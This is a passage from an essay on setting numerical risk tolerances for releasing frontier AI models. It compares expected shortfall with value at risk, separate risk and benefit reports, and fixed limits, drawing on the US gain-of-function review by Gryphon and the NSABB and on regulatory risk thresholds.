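Value at risk would stay at $1 billion even if the chance of the attack were 1 in 200. It would change only if the chance rose above 1%, and then it would jump to $10 trillion. A company that managed its risks by this measure would have no reason to make the attack less likely. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall for banks' trading losses, partly because value at risk ignores how bad the worst losses are.

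Expected shortfall is only as accurate as the estimate of the attack's probability. With a 1 in 200 chance it would be about $5 trillion, and with a 1 in a million chance about $2 billion. Estimating it by simulation adds further error. If the company simulates 10,000 years, the worst 1% is 100 of them, and expected shortfall is $1 billion if no attack happens, $101 billion if one does and $201 billion if two do. Because a simulation this long can easily miss the attack, the company should calculate the attack's contribution directly.

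The $101 billion figure, like an expected value, could come from one enormous loss or many fairly large ones. Ziosi and colleagues list both measures among the standard ways of summarising a range of outcomes, but found little research on applying any such measure to advanced AI.

### Separate reports on risks and benefits

Another remedy is to describe the risks and benefits in separate reports and have somebody explain in writing whether the benefits justify the risks. In the example, the risk report would list expected losses of $1.5 billion, two-thirds of them from the attack, and the benefit report would list expected gains of $3.3 billion. The gains then couldn't push the attack off a short list or reduce it to part of a total. Staff would still have to avoid using the crude matrix.

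The United States tried something similar with gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. Two research groups had altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between mammals. In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It then commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for recommendations.

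Gryphon presented its findings at a meeting in January 2016. The slides, NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), describe three separate assessments. For accidents, Gryphon multiplied the probability of an infection outside the laboratory by the probability that the outbreak would escape local control and by the consequences of a global outbreak. It used partly numerical methods for theft and sabotage, and described the benefits without numbers.

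In its risk assessment, Gryphon warned that a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people who caught it would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Gryphon also found that deliberate acts deserved as much attention as accidents. If someone secretly infected the public using a stolen virus or infected animal just once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents.

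Separate reports kept the catastrophic risk visible but gave the NSABB's working group no common measure for weighing risks against benefits. The group's draft of 6 May 2016, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, says that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed project because nobody had estimated how likely the benefits were.

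The working group combined several methods. Research that could make a pathogen both highly contagious and highly dangerous would need an extra review before being funded, and reviewers would then judge each project's risks and benefits. The group also concluded that some studies shouldn't go ahead because their potential benefits don't justify the risks. This approach resembles a capability threshold followed by a risk-benefit determination, though neither step uses a number.

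The case also shows that a report can obscure a catastrophic risk even when it covers only risks. Gryphon mostly measured how much an experiment would increase the danger compared with an unmodified virus. For pandemic flu, its baseline was the 1918 strain, which was already so dangerous that hardly any change seemed to make it much worse. The working group warned that such a baseline "may obscure significant risks". An AI developer that reports only its marginal risk can obscure significant risks in the same way.

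Separate assessments also take time to produce and read. Gryphon's took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages. The biologist Klotz (2015) had less than a month to respond and chose to discuss only one chapter, in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. A board with two long reports might read only the one that interests it. Risks and benefits can also come from the same experiment, or the same ability of an AI model, so each report needs to include that connection.

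### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Existing limits differ so much that they seem unlikely to rest on a common principle. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators accept an annual probability of anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion for an accident killing 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous goods treat a chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for some fixed installations and tunnels set that boundary at 1 in a billion.

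Some of this variation may be reasonable, because activities differ in their benefits and in how cheaply operators can make them safer. But most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators tried to calculate theirs by using airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it tolerates, then applying that ratio to shipping. The same method would work badly for AI, since much of the benefit of a scientific discovery never shows up as revenue.

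A company that states no numerical risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance and pointed out that the developer would operate with one even if it never wrote it down. This is a good reason to publish even a rough number, which outsiders can then debate.

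It is less clear who should choose the number. Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally choose it, because companies don't bear most of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, says the final decision needs public debate. A regulator would have to consider the total risk as well as each company's share. If ten developers each kept to a limit of 1 in a million, together they could impose a risk of 1 in 100,000.

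HSE says its figures are guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Industry hasn't always followed that advice, judging by the title of a paper by safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### Limits need probabilities too

A limit doesn't remove the disagreement about how likely the attack is. Its risk is 5,000 times over the company's limit if the expert who says 1 in 200 is right, but within the limit if the one who says 1 in a million is right.

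Very strict limits may even be impossible to meet, because staff also have to allow for mistakes in their analysis. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100 whenever the analysis is wrong, they would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the analysis is right to show that the overall risk is below 1 in a million. Hardly anyone can honestly claim that about a new technology, so the limit might amount to a ban.

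This is a serious objection to a limit of 1 in a million, but a weaker one to limits in general, because the release's expected value and expected shortfall depend on the same probability. The practical response is to choose a limit that evidence could show a model meets, and to check it through things staff can measure, such as capability and the strength of safeguards. HSE faced a similar objection to publishing figures on the risks of nuclear power. Many experts thought such figures were too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand, but HSE published them because it believed the public should have an accurate account.

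Limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody controls the final figure. This helps only if the estimates are honest. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success if the previous ones succeed. The overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If all five assessors halve their estimates, it falls to 1 in 3.2 million, and a risk that was ten times the company's limit is now below it. Outside assessors or a regulator would need to check the estimate for each step as well as the total.

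### What strict limits forbid

A limit that no benefit can override may require giving up large benefits for a very small improvement in safety. If the chance of the attack were 1.01 in a million, the company would have to give up all its expected gains or reduce the risk by 0.01 in a million. That reduction is worth $100,000 a year on average, while the expected gains are $3.3 billion.

The limit could also block a release that would save more people than it killed. Suppose, as before, that faster medical research would save 150 people a year on average. If the attack had a 2 in a million chance, it would kill two people a year on average, but the limit would still forbid the release. The NSABB's working group had a similar worry about "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Almost any technology can conceivably lead to disaster, so strict use of the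 rule would block a great deal of useful work.

The objection is strong if the estimate of 2 in a million is right. But if we allow for a flawed analysis, as before, the probability is about 1 in 2,000. The attack would then kill 500 people a year on average, more than three times as many as the research would save.

Limits can also be less rigid. HSE allows exceptions, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a limit could require a company to notify its board or regulator, which might have the power to block the release. The regulator could then approve a model at 1.01 in a million and reject one at 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that the company can try to persuade whoever decides, and it will cite the model's benefits to do so.

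### The risk of refusing

A limit on releases can also increase the chance of catastrophe if it holds back a model that would have helped prevent one. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

Suppose a natural pandemic as deadly as the attack has a 12 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and the model would help scientists develop vaccines fast enough to reduce this to 10 in 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe from either cause is then about 11 in 10,000 with the release and 12 in 10,000 without it. The company's limit covers only catastrophes that the model causes, so it would forbid the release even though releasing the model is safer.

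To avoid this, the company could estimate the total chance of a catastrophe for every option, including doing nothing. This is still a kind of netting, but it only weighs one chance of mass death against another, so productivity still doesn't count. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle of this sort, "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere.

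The principle would be easy to abuse. A company can always say that its next model might prevent a pandemic, and it may have even less evidence for that than for its estimate of the attack. The company should have to show how the model would speed up vaccines in as much detail as it describes how an attacker might use the model. Even then, someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one might oppose the release.
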